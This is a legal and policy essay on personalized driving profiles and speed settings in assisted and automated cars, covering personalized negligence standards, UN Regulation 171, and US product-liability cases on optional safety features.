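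The argument is strong because a single standard makes some people take too much care and others too little. It also gives dangerous drivers no legal reward for becoming safer, since their duty stays the same. Different speeds may also protect people nearby better. If drivers with slow reactions must go slower, the danger to a pedestrian varies less from car to car than if everyone drives at 35 mph.

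Courts already adjust the reasonable-person standard for some people. They expect more of doctors than of laypeople, and they may expect a paralyzed driver to install special brakes. For courts that can't make fine distinctions, Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest using a few levels, such as limits of 15, 20 and 25 mph for different drivers on the same road. *What Is Personalized Law?* (Ben-Shahar, 2022) extends the idea to traffic law, so that dangerous drivers would have to go slower or pay higher fines. Evidence of how a person drives may also be easier to get than it was in 2016, when insurers were already offering devices that record it. A car that learns from its user collects similar information as part of its normal operation.

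But an efficient standard can leave some third parties worse off. In one of the article's numerical examples, a risky person spends $26 on precautions and leaves other people with $3 of expected harm, while a safe person spends $6 and leaves them with $11. The safe person's total is lower, $17 against $29, so the article would allow that person to take fewer precautions, even though other people face more expected harm as a result.

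Ben-Shahar and Porat conclude that the case for personalization is strongest when it raises the standard of care for risky people. Victims would clearly gain if courts raised the standard for risky and skilled people and kept everyone else at the average. Under that approach, a car's software could impose a lower maximum speed on a driver with slow reactions, but never a higher one on a driver with fast reactions.

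### Replies about predictability and equality

Tindal's remark about the length of a foot was partly an objection to unpredictability, and the four Australian judges support him. Ben-Shahar and Porat answer that drivers know their own abilities better than the average driver's, so a personal standard should be easier to anticipate. They admit that new drivers may not know their own skills and that people tend to overestimate them. Gillis (2024), in *Unstable Personalized Law*, adds that the predictions behind a personalized rule can change over time, which changes the rule. The same driving could then be lawful in March and negligent in June.

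A driver's knowledge of their own abilities also doesn't help people outside the car. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross relies on how cars usually behave and has no way of knowing the driver's reaction time.

The objection about equal treatment is weaker than it first appears. Ben-Shahar argues that treating people alike while ignoring relevant differences is itself unjust. The Oxford law professor Sandy Steel offers a stronger version of that argument in *Reasonable You*. Steel argues that an identical standard is far more burdensome for some people to meet than for others. If morality requires everyone to bear the same burden for other people's safety, only a personalized standard can achieve that.

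Steel also thinks the risk-based part of the proposal is less radical than its proponents suggest, because a clumsy person already has to take extra precautions to be as safe as an ordinary one. But he doubts that courts use impersonal standards only because personal information is hard to obtain. For example, if smoke from a barbecue withers a neighbor's delicate orchids, the neighbor has no claim, even if the person barbecuing knew about the orchids. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) gives another reason for uniformity: shared rules protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect. If every driver has a different limit, it is hard to tell whether the police or an algorithm is treating one group more harshly.

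### Skill is not taste

The argument for personalized standards of care, even if correct, gives little support to someone who simply likes driving fast. Ben-Shahar and Porat want courts to demand more care from impulsive people and thrill-seekers because they are riskier. Under their approach, a driver's record of choosing the Mad Max setting would be a reason to hold that driver to a stricter standard.

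Personal taste could still affect how much care the standard requires. According to the article, people with lower skill, "or whose private cost of taking precautions is higher", should take less care. An impatient driver could claim that having to drive at only 30 mph is a real private cost. Steel's argument about equal burdens seems open to the same claim, since a slow drive is a heavier burden for someone who hates it.

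The claim should probably fail. Impatience is easier to fake than poor eyesight, which a court can test, and an impatient person can often leave home earlier. A review on Jotwell, a site that discusses legal scholarship, gives a more basic objection based on theories of corrective justice, which treat negligence as a matter between two equal people. If the standard depends on one party's peculiarities, that party sets the terms for both. This is more troubling when the peculiarity is a preference rather than a disability, because the pedestrian would be giving up safety for another person's enjoyment.

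Eidenmueller (2022) argues in *Why Personalized Law?* that personalized law fits most naturally with welfarism, the view that laws should aim at the greatest total well-being. A welfarist has some reason to count the pleasure of a fast drive, although the pleasure would have to be very large to outweigh a death. Someone who thinks, like Keating, that the pedestrian's claim is stronger than a sum of well-being reflects would leave that pleasure out.

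A driving profile is poor evidence of skill. A user who chooses Hurry from a menu is expressing a preference, which is no guide to how quickly that user would brake.

### When software is the driver

Courts need a standard for judging how an automated driving system behaves. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott proposes that courts judge a computer's conduct under negligence, rather than the stricter rules that can apply to products, when its supplier can show that it is safer than a reasonable person. He expects that courts will eventually judge human drivers against safer machines. A person who took over from the software and caused a crash it would have avoided might then be negligent, even if they drove as well as an ordinary person.

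In *How Can I Tell If My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021), Karni Chagal-Feferkorn argues for a separate "reasonable algorithm" standard that allows for the different strengths and weaknesses of people and machines. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, would instead hold a computer driver to the duty of care that a human driver owes. Under their approach, a good safety record across the fleet would not excuse hitting a pedestrian whom an attentive human driver would have avoided.

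The benchmark affects what a passenger may ask for. A car whose software reacts in half a second could travel at about 59 km/h and still stop within 27.7 meters, the distance the driver in the earlier example needed at 50 km/h. If the car is compared only with a human driver, a passenger in a hurry can argue that it is as careful at 59 km/h as a person is at 50, at least where the speed limit allows it. The argument is imperfect because the faster car hits harder when it can't stop in time. Regulators who use a "competent and careful driver" as their benchmark will also have to address this argument.

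The request looks worse when the standard is a reasonable algorithm. The same software would stop about 7 meters sooner at 50 km/h, so the passenger is asking for a faster ride with a longer stopping distance. Ben-Shahar and Porat's view of skill supports this stricter standard, since they would demand more care from anyone who can prevent accidents more easily. Under their approach, the machine's faster reactions would be used to protect the person crossing the street.

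## Which choices traffic rules leave to the driver

Courts apply the reasonable-person standard after a crash, but regulators must decide what a car's controls may offer all its users when the manufacturer applies to sell it. The most detailed rules of this kind for driver assistance are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which runs the forum where governments negotiate vehicle standards. Countries with type approval check new models against those standards.

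The regulation's wording has three grades of strictness. A system that "shall" do something must do it in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for conditions in which the system can't do it. "Shall be designed to" means the authority mainly inspects the design, because performance is hard to test directly. The system only has to aim to detect the speed limit, which affects how much say the driver needs.

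### Caution lasts and haste expires

The driver may set a maximum speed, even one above the limit the car has detected. If the driver sets 60 km/h on a 50 km/h street, the car accepts 60 as the maximum and gives at least a visual signal that it is over the limit. If the street then enters a 30 km/h zone, the maximum automatically drops to 30, and the driver must set it again to go faster. Makers may add a prompt that lets the driver reject the change before it happens. If the driver instead sets 40 on the 50 km/h street and then turns onto a road with a limit of 70, the maximum stays at 40.

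Paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 prohibits the system from letting the driver set a "default offset" that would keep the car's maximum speed above whatever limit it detects. Tesla's Speed Offset is that kind of setting, so an authority could not approve it under this regulation. The prohibition would arguably also cover a profile that drove 10 percent over every limit. It would not apply to a profile that changed only how gently the car accelerates.

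Whatever settings the driver chooses, the system may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country where the car is. The driver can still go faster by pressing the accelerator, but the manufacturer must ensure that the car doesn't then drop its steering support in a way the driver can't handle.

A car's sideways acceleration in a bend must normally stay within 3 m/s². The system may exceed that only if the car is at or below the detected speed limit and meets other conditions, so a driver can't combine speeding with the sharpest cornering.

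### Gaps and lane changes

The regulation is much more permissive about following distance. The system has to help the driver keep the gap national traffic rules require. For cars and vans, it meets that duty if it either permanently displays the chosen gap setting or notifies the driver, the first time it comes on during a trip, that the setting is below 2 seconds. The regulation sets no numerical minimum, and nothing in these provisions makes a short setting expire.

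A notice is an odd remedy for this risk because it informs the driver who chose the gap but not the people in the car ahead. It may remind a driver who picked a 1-second gap months ago and forgot, but it does not protect anyone from a driver who prefers that gap.

For lane changes, paragraph 6.2.4.1 of the UNECE rules requires a system designed so that an approaching vehicle in the target lane never has to brake harder than 3 m/s², less than half the deceleration of a hard stop on a dry road. After that braking, the two vehicles must still be at least as far apart as the distance the assisted car covers in 1 second.

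The calculation gives the driver behind some time before braking begins. That allowance is 0.4 seconds from the moment the assisted car's front tire crosses the lane marking, provided the system had the approaching vehicle in full view for at least 1 second beforehand while the car was already moving sideways. Otherwise it is 1.4 seconds. The distance needed when the tire crosses the line is therefore

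distance = speed difference × allowance + speed difference² ÷ (2 × 3) + own speed × 1 second

A car moving at 100 km/h into a lane where another vehicle approaches at 130 km/h, or 8.3 m/s faster, needs a gap of about 43 meters with the short allowance and 51 with the long one. If both vehicles travel at 100 km/h, it still needs 28 meters. The learned lane change in the earlier example left 8 meters at 100 km/h, so it would fail by a wide margin. The lane change its user approved, with a gap of 1 second, would pass only if the vehicle behind wasn't catching up.

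The car must normally also signal for at least 3 seconds before it crosses the line. If it detects nobody behind, it must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond the range of its sensors at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. For lane changes that the system suggests and the driver confirms, it must assume a speed 10 percent over the limit, again capped at 130 km/h. This allows for other people driving that fast, although the rules bar drivers from setting a standing 10 percent offset themselves.

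A driver can thus request lane changes as often as they like without any control over how small a gap the car accepts.

### What a stored choice leaves out

The regulation gives drivers more freedom with a one-time override than with a standing preference. When the driver releases the accelerator, the system returns to its current maximum speed.

The EU does something similar with intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and either warns the driver or limits the vehicle's speed. The EU requires this feature in new cars, vans, trucks and buses. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on every time they start the vehicle.

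| Choice | Permitted? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the accelerator to exceed the set speed | Yes | Releasing it |
| Setting a maximum above the current limit | Yes, with a signal | A lower limit, unless the driver rejects the change |
| Setting a maximum below the limit | Yes | The driver |
| Storing an offset above every limit | No | |
| Following at under 2 seconds | Yes, with a display or notice | The driver |
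| Making a driver behind brake harder than 3 m/s² | No | |
| Switching off EU speed assistance | Yes | The next start |

Deciding to exceed a speed limit while driving differs from storing an offset in advance. Whether it makes sense to exceed a limit depends on things the driver can see at the time, such as a sign the camera misread. Someone who stores an offset does so before any of those things has happened, so none of them can justify the choice, which expresses only a general wish to go faster.

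In practice, there can be little difference between a standing offset above the speed limit and a maximum that the driver must raise again after each sign. On a motorway where the limit stays at 110 km/h for 200 kilometers, a driver who wants to go 120 only has to set it once. In a town, a determined driver can raise the maximum after every sign, which has the same effect as an offset but takes more button presses. The rule makes speeding inconvenient, which probably deters people who speed from habit more than those who do it deliberately.

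The European Commission requires vehicle makers to report how much of the time drivers leave speed assistance switched on, and how much of the time they observe or override the limit it detects. These figures give some indication of how inconvenient drivers find it. National authorities were to pass on the totals every six months for two years from July 2024. The totals do not have to distinguish between kinds of road, so they may not show whether override rates are high on residential streets, which would suggest that an off switch leaves too much to the driver.

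### The argument in Geneva

Governments disagreed about how much control drivers should have over speed. In September 2023, the UNECE working party on automated vehicles met in Geneva to choose between two options for the draft regulation. The session report, reproduced with the European Commission Joint Research Center's *Assessment of speed variance* (2023), refers to the options only by number. Judging by the arguments for each, option 1 let the driver set the maximum speed, while option 2 tied it to the speed limit the car detected.

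OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, wanted the driver to decide. It argued that cars misread signs, roads are badly marked, some situations are ambiguous, speedometers are slightly off, and only the driver can judge the flow of traffic. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, replied that nothing justifies setting a speed above the limit. It wanted systems to enforce the limits they detect, and called letting drivers override them with the accelerator pedal a good compromise. Norway supported option 2, but the working party chose option 1, which France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom supported.

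Most of OICA's reasons are better reasons for an override than for an offset. If the camera reads 30 from a sign on a slip road, the driver needs a way to correct it there, and adding 10 percent to every correctly read limit doesn't help. A small tolerance is enough for speedometer error. The EU allows up to 3 percent for its speed warnings, which is 1.5 km/h on a 50 km/h street.

The finished regulation seems to reflect this. The driver kept control of the maximum speed, as OICA wanted, but lost the standing offset. Drafting continued for months after the meeting. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*, a register of the negotiating papers, lists comments on the speed provisions from Britain and the European Commission at the end of November.

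### Keeping up with traffic

OICA's point about traffic flow is harder to answer, and the Commission's own research center gave it some support. The center's representative presented evidence that roads where speeds vary more have more crashes, and concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing only some. If assisted cars keep to 50 while other cars drive at 60, speeds on that road vary more than before.

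To see how far this argument goes in a simple model, suppose traffic on a 50 km/h road travels at 60 km/h, and a growing share of cars begins to keep to the limit. The last column applies the exponent of 5.5 that Elvik and colleagues estimated for deaths.

| Share of cars at 50 | Average speed | Spread (standard deviation) | Deaths, compared with all cars at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 km/h | 3 km/h | 9% fewer |
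| 50% | 55 km/h | 5 km/h | 38% fewer |
| 90% | 51 km/h | 3 km/h | 59% fewer |
| 100% | 50 km/h | 0 km/h | 63% fewer |

The variation in speed grows until half the cars comply, then shrinks. When half comply, the extra variation would have to raise deaths by about 60 percent to cancel the benefit of lower speeds. When only a tenth comply, it would have to raise them by about 10 percent, which is more plausible, so the argument that variation cancels the benefit is strongest while assisted cars are rare. I would treat these figures as rough, since the studies behind the exponent may already include some effect of variation.

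The argument for matching the speed of traffic also depends on who else is using the road. Variation in speed matters mainly for collisions between vehicles. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car doing 60 is no safer because the cars around it are also doing 60. The argument is stronger on motorways, which pedestrians and cyclists can't use. Still, in their reanalysis of Australian crashes, Elvik and colleagues found that a single driver's risk rose with speed, which one would not expect if matching everyone else were safest.

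If variation in speed is the problem, slowing the fast cars also reduces it. The research center's conclusion about managing all vehicles therefore supports speed assistance in every car more than a faster setting in some. UN Regulation 171 does require systems to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic, but only by adapting in a "safety-oriented way".

### Maneuvers the car begins

Under the original regulation, a system must be designed to follow national traffic rules when it starts a maneuver itself. When the driver starts one, the system only assists and doesn't guarantee that the maneuver is legal. This distinction had little practical effect at first, because the regulation left the detailed requirements for system-initiated maneuvers blank.

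Later amendments to UN R171 filled gaps in the earlier rules. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the latest version allows a car to overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere, including in towns. The session report in UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) records that China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and that Norway's representative worried that assistance was coming too close to automated driving. Governments adopted the amendments in June 2026, and UNECE lists speed limit assistance and following distance among the subjects they cover.

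If a driver chooses an assertive profile in March and the car changes lanes on its own in June, the system, rather than the driver, has started that lane change. The system's design should therefore have to follow the traffic rules for that lane change, however assertive the profile is. On this reading, drivers give up some discretion as their cars do more of the driving.

ETSC objects that drivers remain fully responsible for what the car does while having less reason to pay attention, and that eye-tracking cameras can't tell whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it. This also weakens the case for relying on drivers to override the car, because a driver who isn't paying attention won't correct a misread speed limit, whether the car reads it as too high or too low.

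### When software is the legal driver

On 24 June 2026 the UNECE forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. They share most of their content but differ in legal force (Inside Global Tech, 2026, a law firm's blog). One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into law. The other is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement that covers countries including Japan and South Korea, as well as the EU. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognize one another's approvals.

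On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of draft Regulation 185, the binding regulation on driverless vehicles, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

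Both texts require a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver and to obey traffic rules. The earlier argument that quick reactions justify a faster ride therefore fails in part, because a robotaxi may not drive at 59 km/h where the limit is 50, however quickly it could stop.

Below the speed limit, faster reactions could still justify letting software drive faster than a careful person would. Suppose a careful person would slow to 40 km/h on a crowded 50 km/h street and need about 20 meters to stop. Software that reacts in half a second can stop in the same distance from about 49 km/h. Whether a passenger should be able to ask for 49 depends on how the maker applies the benchmark. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposed explanation of the rule, allows makers to compare the system with a reference driver or to look at its behavior.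 Comparing stopping distances would support the passenger's request, but comparing behavior probably would not, because a careful driver on that street does 40. A version of the guidance published by UNECE does not presume that any one approach is better, so each maker can choose, as long as it explains the choice.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, supported the global technical regulation but objected to some of the draft wording on the duty to obey traffic rules. It argued that American traffic laws can't serve as an objective federal standard because they differ from place to place and often call for judgment. It preferred a duty to avoid unreasonable risk. China has tried to make traffic rules measurable. A Chinese test method summarized in UNECE (2025) holds automated cars to the same rules as human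 drivers and breaks those rules down into 398 criteria.

Replacing traffic rules with a test of unreasonable risk would give users more choice but might put third parties at greater risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), an earlier EU law on fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users compared with a manually driven vehicle. Read literally, this definition adds the risks to both groups together, so a setting that made passengers much safer and pedestrians slightly less safe could pass.

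The same EU law gives more guidance on what people inside the vehicle may request. It distinguishes strategic choices, such as destinations and stopping points, from the real-time work of driving, which includes lane choice, overtaking and which gaps to accept. An on-board operator may change the route or the stops, ask the vehicle to come to a safe halt and, when the vehicle is stationary, confirm a maneuver the system proposes. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask it to move to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h. The system does the driving in every case. The law does not include speed, following distance or assertiveness among the operator's permitted requests. This doesn't expressly forbid a comfort setting, but it leaves those choices to the system.

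### Britain's bargain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides legal responsibility for a self-driving car between its user and the company that obtained its authorization. When the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat may be a "user-in-charge", who generally commits no offense if the car speeds or runs a red light. The company answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

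This immunity weakens the user's claim to choose a speed. A driver who sets an assisted car above the limit risks a fine, while a user-in-charge with the same control could have the car speed without that risk. A company that is responsible for the car's driving has good reason not to offer that control.

The Act requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles that will determine how careful the car must be. Ministers must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025. Gardner (*UN automated driving regulation*, 2026) expected Britain to draw on the UN rules for technical requirements, but in July 2026 still listed the Act's secondary legislation and guidance as work to be done.

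### When breaking a rule is safer

Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, and the only way past is over a solid white line. An assistance system approved under UN Regulation 171 may not propose crossing a line that traffic law forbids it to cross, but the driver can take over and go around the van. A driverless car that refused to cross the line would stay stuck behind the van and might tempt the drivers behind it to try a more dangerous maneuver.

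Traffic law often contains its own exceptions, and software that ignores them applies the rules wrongly. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. UN Regulation 171 lets a car leave its lane to open a path for an ambulance where national rules require and allow it. The draft global regulation required automated systems to comply with traffic rules "in accordance with the application of relevant law", which can be read as including such exceptions.

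Harder cases arise when the law has no exception and obeying it is more dangerous than breaking it. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), two people had walked along a highway with their backs to the traffic, although a statute required pedestrians to face it. Traffic was much heavier on the other side, and New York's highest court refused to call them negligent for choosing the safer side.

In an early European discussion of automated vehicles, the road safety research center CEESAR (2016) proposed that they should "respect smartly" the rules, without disturbing other vehicles or creating safety risks. The phrase fits the van and the walkers, but an owner could also use it to justify doing 60 with the traffic. It therefore needs a limit, and a workable one is to accept only reasons that come from the road and would hold for any user in the same seat. A van blocking the lane would qualify, but being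 late for a meeting would not. The software can act on reasons that qualify for every user, so they leave nothing to personalize.

Overtaking shows how a user's wish can be mistaken for a reason of this kind. Suppose a driver on a two-lane road with a limit of 90 km/h wants to pass a truck doing 80, and has to gain 80 meters on it. At 90, the maneuver takes 29 seconds and 720 meters. At 100, it takes 14 seconds and 400 meters, much of it in the oncoming lane. Speeding shortens the maneuver, but the driver could have stayed behind the truck. UN Regulation 171 avoids the problem by forbidding assisted lane changes into a lane meant for oncoming traffic.

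A medical emergency fits the test less well. Most people would accept that a passenger having a heart attack has a reason to hurry, but the emergency arises inside the car, and the software may be unable to verify it. A human driver can speed and explain later. Under the EU's list of requests, the closest a robotaxi passenger can come is to change the destination to a hospital. Driving 10 kilometers at 60 km/h instead of 50 km/h would save 2 minutes. That might matter to the patient, but passengers who were merely late could also use a button that allowed the extra speed.

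## Who is liable for a setting: the maker, the user or both

If a passenger pressed such a button only because they were late and the robotaxi hit someone, the injured person could bring claims against both the passenger and the company that installed the button. A crash involving a driving profile could lead to the same claims. Negligence law covers the claim against the user. The claim against the maker usually falls under product liability and is often harder to win, because the car did what its engineers intended and its user requested.

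In much of American product liability law, makers are strictly liable, meaning that the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. This rule is simple to apply when a wheel comes off, but a fast profile has no broken part, so the injured person has to show that the design itself is defective.

### Two tests for a defective design

American courts have two main tests for whether a product's design is defective. Florida uses both, according to *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber and three other business groups filed in support of Tesla. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have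 reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a maker is less likely to be liable for a dangerous setting with an honest name than for one with a reassuring name. Someone who selects Mad Max expects a fast, pushy car and gets one, but an ordinary buyer might well not expect a car on Standard to pass a school at 30 mph where the limit is 20, as Magid's did.

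Under the consumer-expectations test, it is also unclear whose expectations count. A pedestrian expects cars to brake for people whatever the driver has selected, but a pedestrian isn't the consumer. Wisconsin's Supreme Court faced this question in *Horst v. Deere* (2009). A father had used an override that let the blades of a riding mower keep turning in reverse, and he backed over his two-year-old son. The court refused to create a separate test based on what bystanders expect and let the jury's verdict for the maker stand. Wisconsin's legislature has since replaced the consumer-expectations test with one that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design.

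The risk-utility test suits settings better. New York juries weigh seven factors, which Chief Judge DiFiore lists in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019). They include the product's usefulness to its user and to the public, the likelihood of injury, the availability of a safer design and whether it would stay functional and affordable. They also include how far the injured person could have avoided the harm by using the product carefully, and how aware they were of the danger. These last two favor a pedestrian, who wasn't using the car and couldn't tell which profile it was in.

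Liability depends much on the alternative design the injured person proposes. A maker defending a fast profile would want the jury to compare it with a car that has no profiles. The injured person can instead propose the same profile with its speed capped at the posted limit on streets where people walk. Owners would keep the brisk acceleration and frequent lane changes and lose only the ability to speed on those streets. In most design cases, an engineer has to persuade the jury that the alternative could work. Here the maker may already sell it, as Tesla does with Sloth, a profile that stays under the limit in the same car.

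To estimate roughly what the jury would weigh, suppose 100,000 cars each travel 3,000 miles a year at 36 mph on streets with a 30 mph limit.

- The extra speed saves 20 seconds a mile, or about 1.67 million hours a year across the fleet. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $33 million.
- At the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 300 million miles of driving at 30 mph would involve 3.6 deaths. With the exponent of 5.5 from Elvik and colleagues, driving at 36 mph would involve 9.8. At $10 million each, the 6.2 additional deaths cost $62 million.

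On these figures, the cap prevents nearly twice as much loss as it causes, not counting injuries. If the death rate on these streets is half the national rate, the loss prevented and the loss caused are about equal, and whether the cap is worthwhile depends on injuries. As before, the exponent is only an approximation when applied to less than all traffic.

Offering a dangerous setting can itself be a design defect under the risk-utility test, because the maker chose to include it and could have left it out or limited it. Under the consumer-expectations test, a setting mainly risks being found defective if it does something its users didn't expect.

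### People who cannot inspect the car

Until the 1960s, it was unclear whether someone who had neither bought nor used a product could rely on strict liability. California's Supreme Court settled the question for that state in a case about a 1962 crash. Sandra Elmore was driving a Rambler station wagon with less than 2,800 miles on it when something fell from underneath and gouged the road. The Rambler swerved onto the wrong side of the road and hit a car driven by Anna Waters. An engineer who examined the Rambler blamed a disconnected drive shaft.

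In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the court allowed Waters, a bystander, to sue both the maker and the dealer. Justice Peters wrote that bystanders should if anything receive "greater protection than the consumer or user", because buyers can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable maker and seller, and bystanders ordinarily cannot.

This contrast is greater for a driving profile than it was for the Rambler. Elmore had noticed a shimmy but could hardly have diagnosed a loose drive shaft. The user of a fast profile chose it by name, feels it working and can turn it off in a few seconds, while a person crossing the road can do none of these things.

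Elmore's case, however, decided who may sue and did not change the meaning of "defective". Everyone would agree that a drive shaft that falls off is defective, but many owners would dispute that a car is defective because it does 36 in a 30 zone. The decision does support a limit on the maker's argument. The maker can count the user's enjoyment as part of a profile's usefulness, but can't treat the user's acceptance of the danger as if the pedestrian had accepted it too.

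### When the buyer turns down the safer version

If a menu includes a cautious profile, an injured person can cite that profile as an alternative design. The maker can respond in its defense that the user could have picked the profile and didn't. Courts have dealt with similar defenses for decades in cases about optional safety equipment.

In the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), a reversing school bus had struck Concetta Scarangella, who drove for the company that owned it. The maker sold an alarm that sounded whenever a bus went into reverse, but the company's president had declined it because, in his words, "it screams". He had worked there for more than 30 years. The company parked its buses in a residential neighborhood where people already complained about noise, and he told drivers to be careful and sound the horn instead. The court ruled for the maker.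 It held that a product without an optional safety feature is not defective if three conditions hold:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and is actually aware that the feature is available.
2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
3. The buyer is in a position to balance the benefits and risks of going without it, given how that buyer plans to use the product.

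The defense makes sense on those facts because the bus company knew its own yard better than the bus maker did. It makes less sense when an ordinary car owner chooses a profile and the person at risk is a stranger.

It is doubtful that most owners meet the first condition. The president of a company with 190 buses knows how a bus behaves in reverse, but when someone bought a Tesla before 2026, the manual did not define the Hurry setting, and an update could later change how the car drove.

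A fast profile may well satisfy the second condition on a clear motorway, but the car keeps the same profile when it turns into a street full of pedestrians. New York's judges have disagreed about how to read this condition. In *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc* (2009), a hinged loading ramp gave way under a warehouse worker when a truck pulled off too early. His employer had declined a device that locks trucks to the dock. Judge Pigott let the design claim proceed because the evidence suggested that the ramp was dangerous in ordinary use, even for a careful worker. Judge Smith dissented, arguing that it is enough if some buyers can safely do without the device. Smith's reading might protect the maker when a car using the fast profile hits someone in town, because the profile is safe on motorways. On Pigott's reading, the defense probably fails because town driving is part of normal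 use.

Pigott also explained why the risk in Scarangella's case was small. The buses reversed only in the yard, where there were no schoolchildren or other outside pedestrians, and the people who worked there could avoid the buses by being careful. Being careful gives much less protection to someone who steps off a curb in front of a car that is going faster than it appears.

The dispute in *Fasolas* was about the third condition. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader to clear land on his family's property. A tree still rooted in the ground slid past the bucket into the open cab and crushed him. The maker sold a plastic cab door for $800 to $1,000, but the rental company had bought its loaders, at about $22,000 each, without one. A lower court denied the maker the optional-equipment defense, partly because the person who bought the loaders for the rental company would never be in danger.

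DiFiore rejected that reasoning and ordered a new trial. She held that a buyer can be in a good position to judge without being personally at risk, and noted that the bus company's president hadn't been at risk either. Taken literally, her holding allows the defense even when the buyer's decision endangers only other people, and the three conditions don't exclude strangers.

Her reasons for trusting the buyer are much weaker when strangers are at risk. A rental company can ask customers what they plan to do and refuse the unsuitable ones. It can also be liable for customers' injuries, so it has a financial interest in their safety. A driver can't choose which pedestrians to meet or give them instructions. The driver may also be liable, but an insurer will often pay much of the damages. Judge Rivera, dissenting, would have kept the defense narrower. She stressed that almost everyone endangered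 by the missing alarm worked for the company that declined it, and that the company controlled where and how they worked.

A court that followed those reasons, rather than the wording of the conditions alone, should probably refuse the defense when the injured person is a pedestrian. Cost is another reason to refuse it, because a speed cap adds almost nothing to the price of a car whose software already reads speed limits. In *Passante*, by contrast, making the dock lock standard would have raised the price of the ramp by more than half, which would have been unfair to buyers who didn't need one.

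Other states are less generous to makers. *When No Good Deed Goes Unpunished*, an article by the law firm network ALFA International, describes a New Jersey decision that safety devices on industrial machinery "should not be left to purchasers". The only exception was for a device that would make the machine unusable for its purpose, and a car that keeps to the speed limit is still usable. In California, once the injured person has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers, according to HunterMaclean's *The Risks & Benefits of Offering Optional Safety Devices*.

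There is a serious case for leaving buyers more choice. The law professor Ausness argues that safety may not always be an absolute priority, and that autonomy, consumer choice, cost and performance can sometimes outweigh it. The *Scarangella* opinion lists the effect on "the range of consumer choice" as something a court may consider. This argument works well for a motorcyclist who removes the crash bars from his own machine, because he bears the risk himself. It would also support allowing a driving profile that takes corners briskly with only the car's owner aboard. It is a much weaker defense for a maker whose customer chose a setting that injured a pedestrian.

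### Making speed possible and encouraging it

Carmakers have long sold cars that can travel far above any speed limit. One man sued General Motors over this after a Chevrolet Impala going about 115 mph rear-ended the car he was in and injured him. He argued that the company should have foreseen that someone would drive that fast, that such speed served no useful purpose, and that the company's advertising encouraged it.

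The plaintiff lost in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967). Judge Knoch held that a maker's duty is to avoid hidden dangers and that the danger of excessive speed is obvious. The company did not have to guard against grossly careless drivers or refrain from publicizing its engines. In the 1966 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, the trial judge had compared cars with guns and knives, whose makers don't have to prevent their misuse. He wrote that setting safety standards for cars "is a legislative problem".

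Judge Kiley's dissent in *Schemel* has held up better than the majority opinion, whose main precedent the Seventh Circuit abandoned in 1977. He emphasized that the plaintiff was an innocent bystander and that the obviousness of a danger does not protect someone who can't avoid it. General Motors had deliberately built in the extra speed and promoted it, so he did not see how its use could count as unintended. He would have let a jury decide after hearing the company's evidence that drivers need reserve power to overtake.

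More than half a century later, Georgia's Supreme Court took a view closer to Kiley's. In September 2015, a driver doing 107 mph ran into the back of Wentworth Maynard's car and severely injured him. She was using Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. According to the Maynards, she had told her passengers that she was trying to reach 100 mph so she could post it. Snapchat pointed to a pop-up that warned people not to use the app while driving.

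In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.* (2022), Justice Colvin decided that a maker must take reasonable care, when choosing between designs, to reduce risks it can reasonably foresee. Someone else's deliberate or unlawful misuse of the product may make a risk harder to foresee, but it doesn't automatically end the duty. The Maynards had alleged enough for their case to continue. The opinion deals only with duty, as Goldman notes in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, so the Maynards still had to prove that the design was unreasonable and that it caused the crash.

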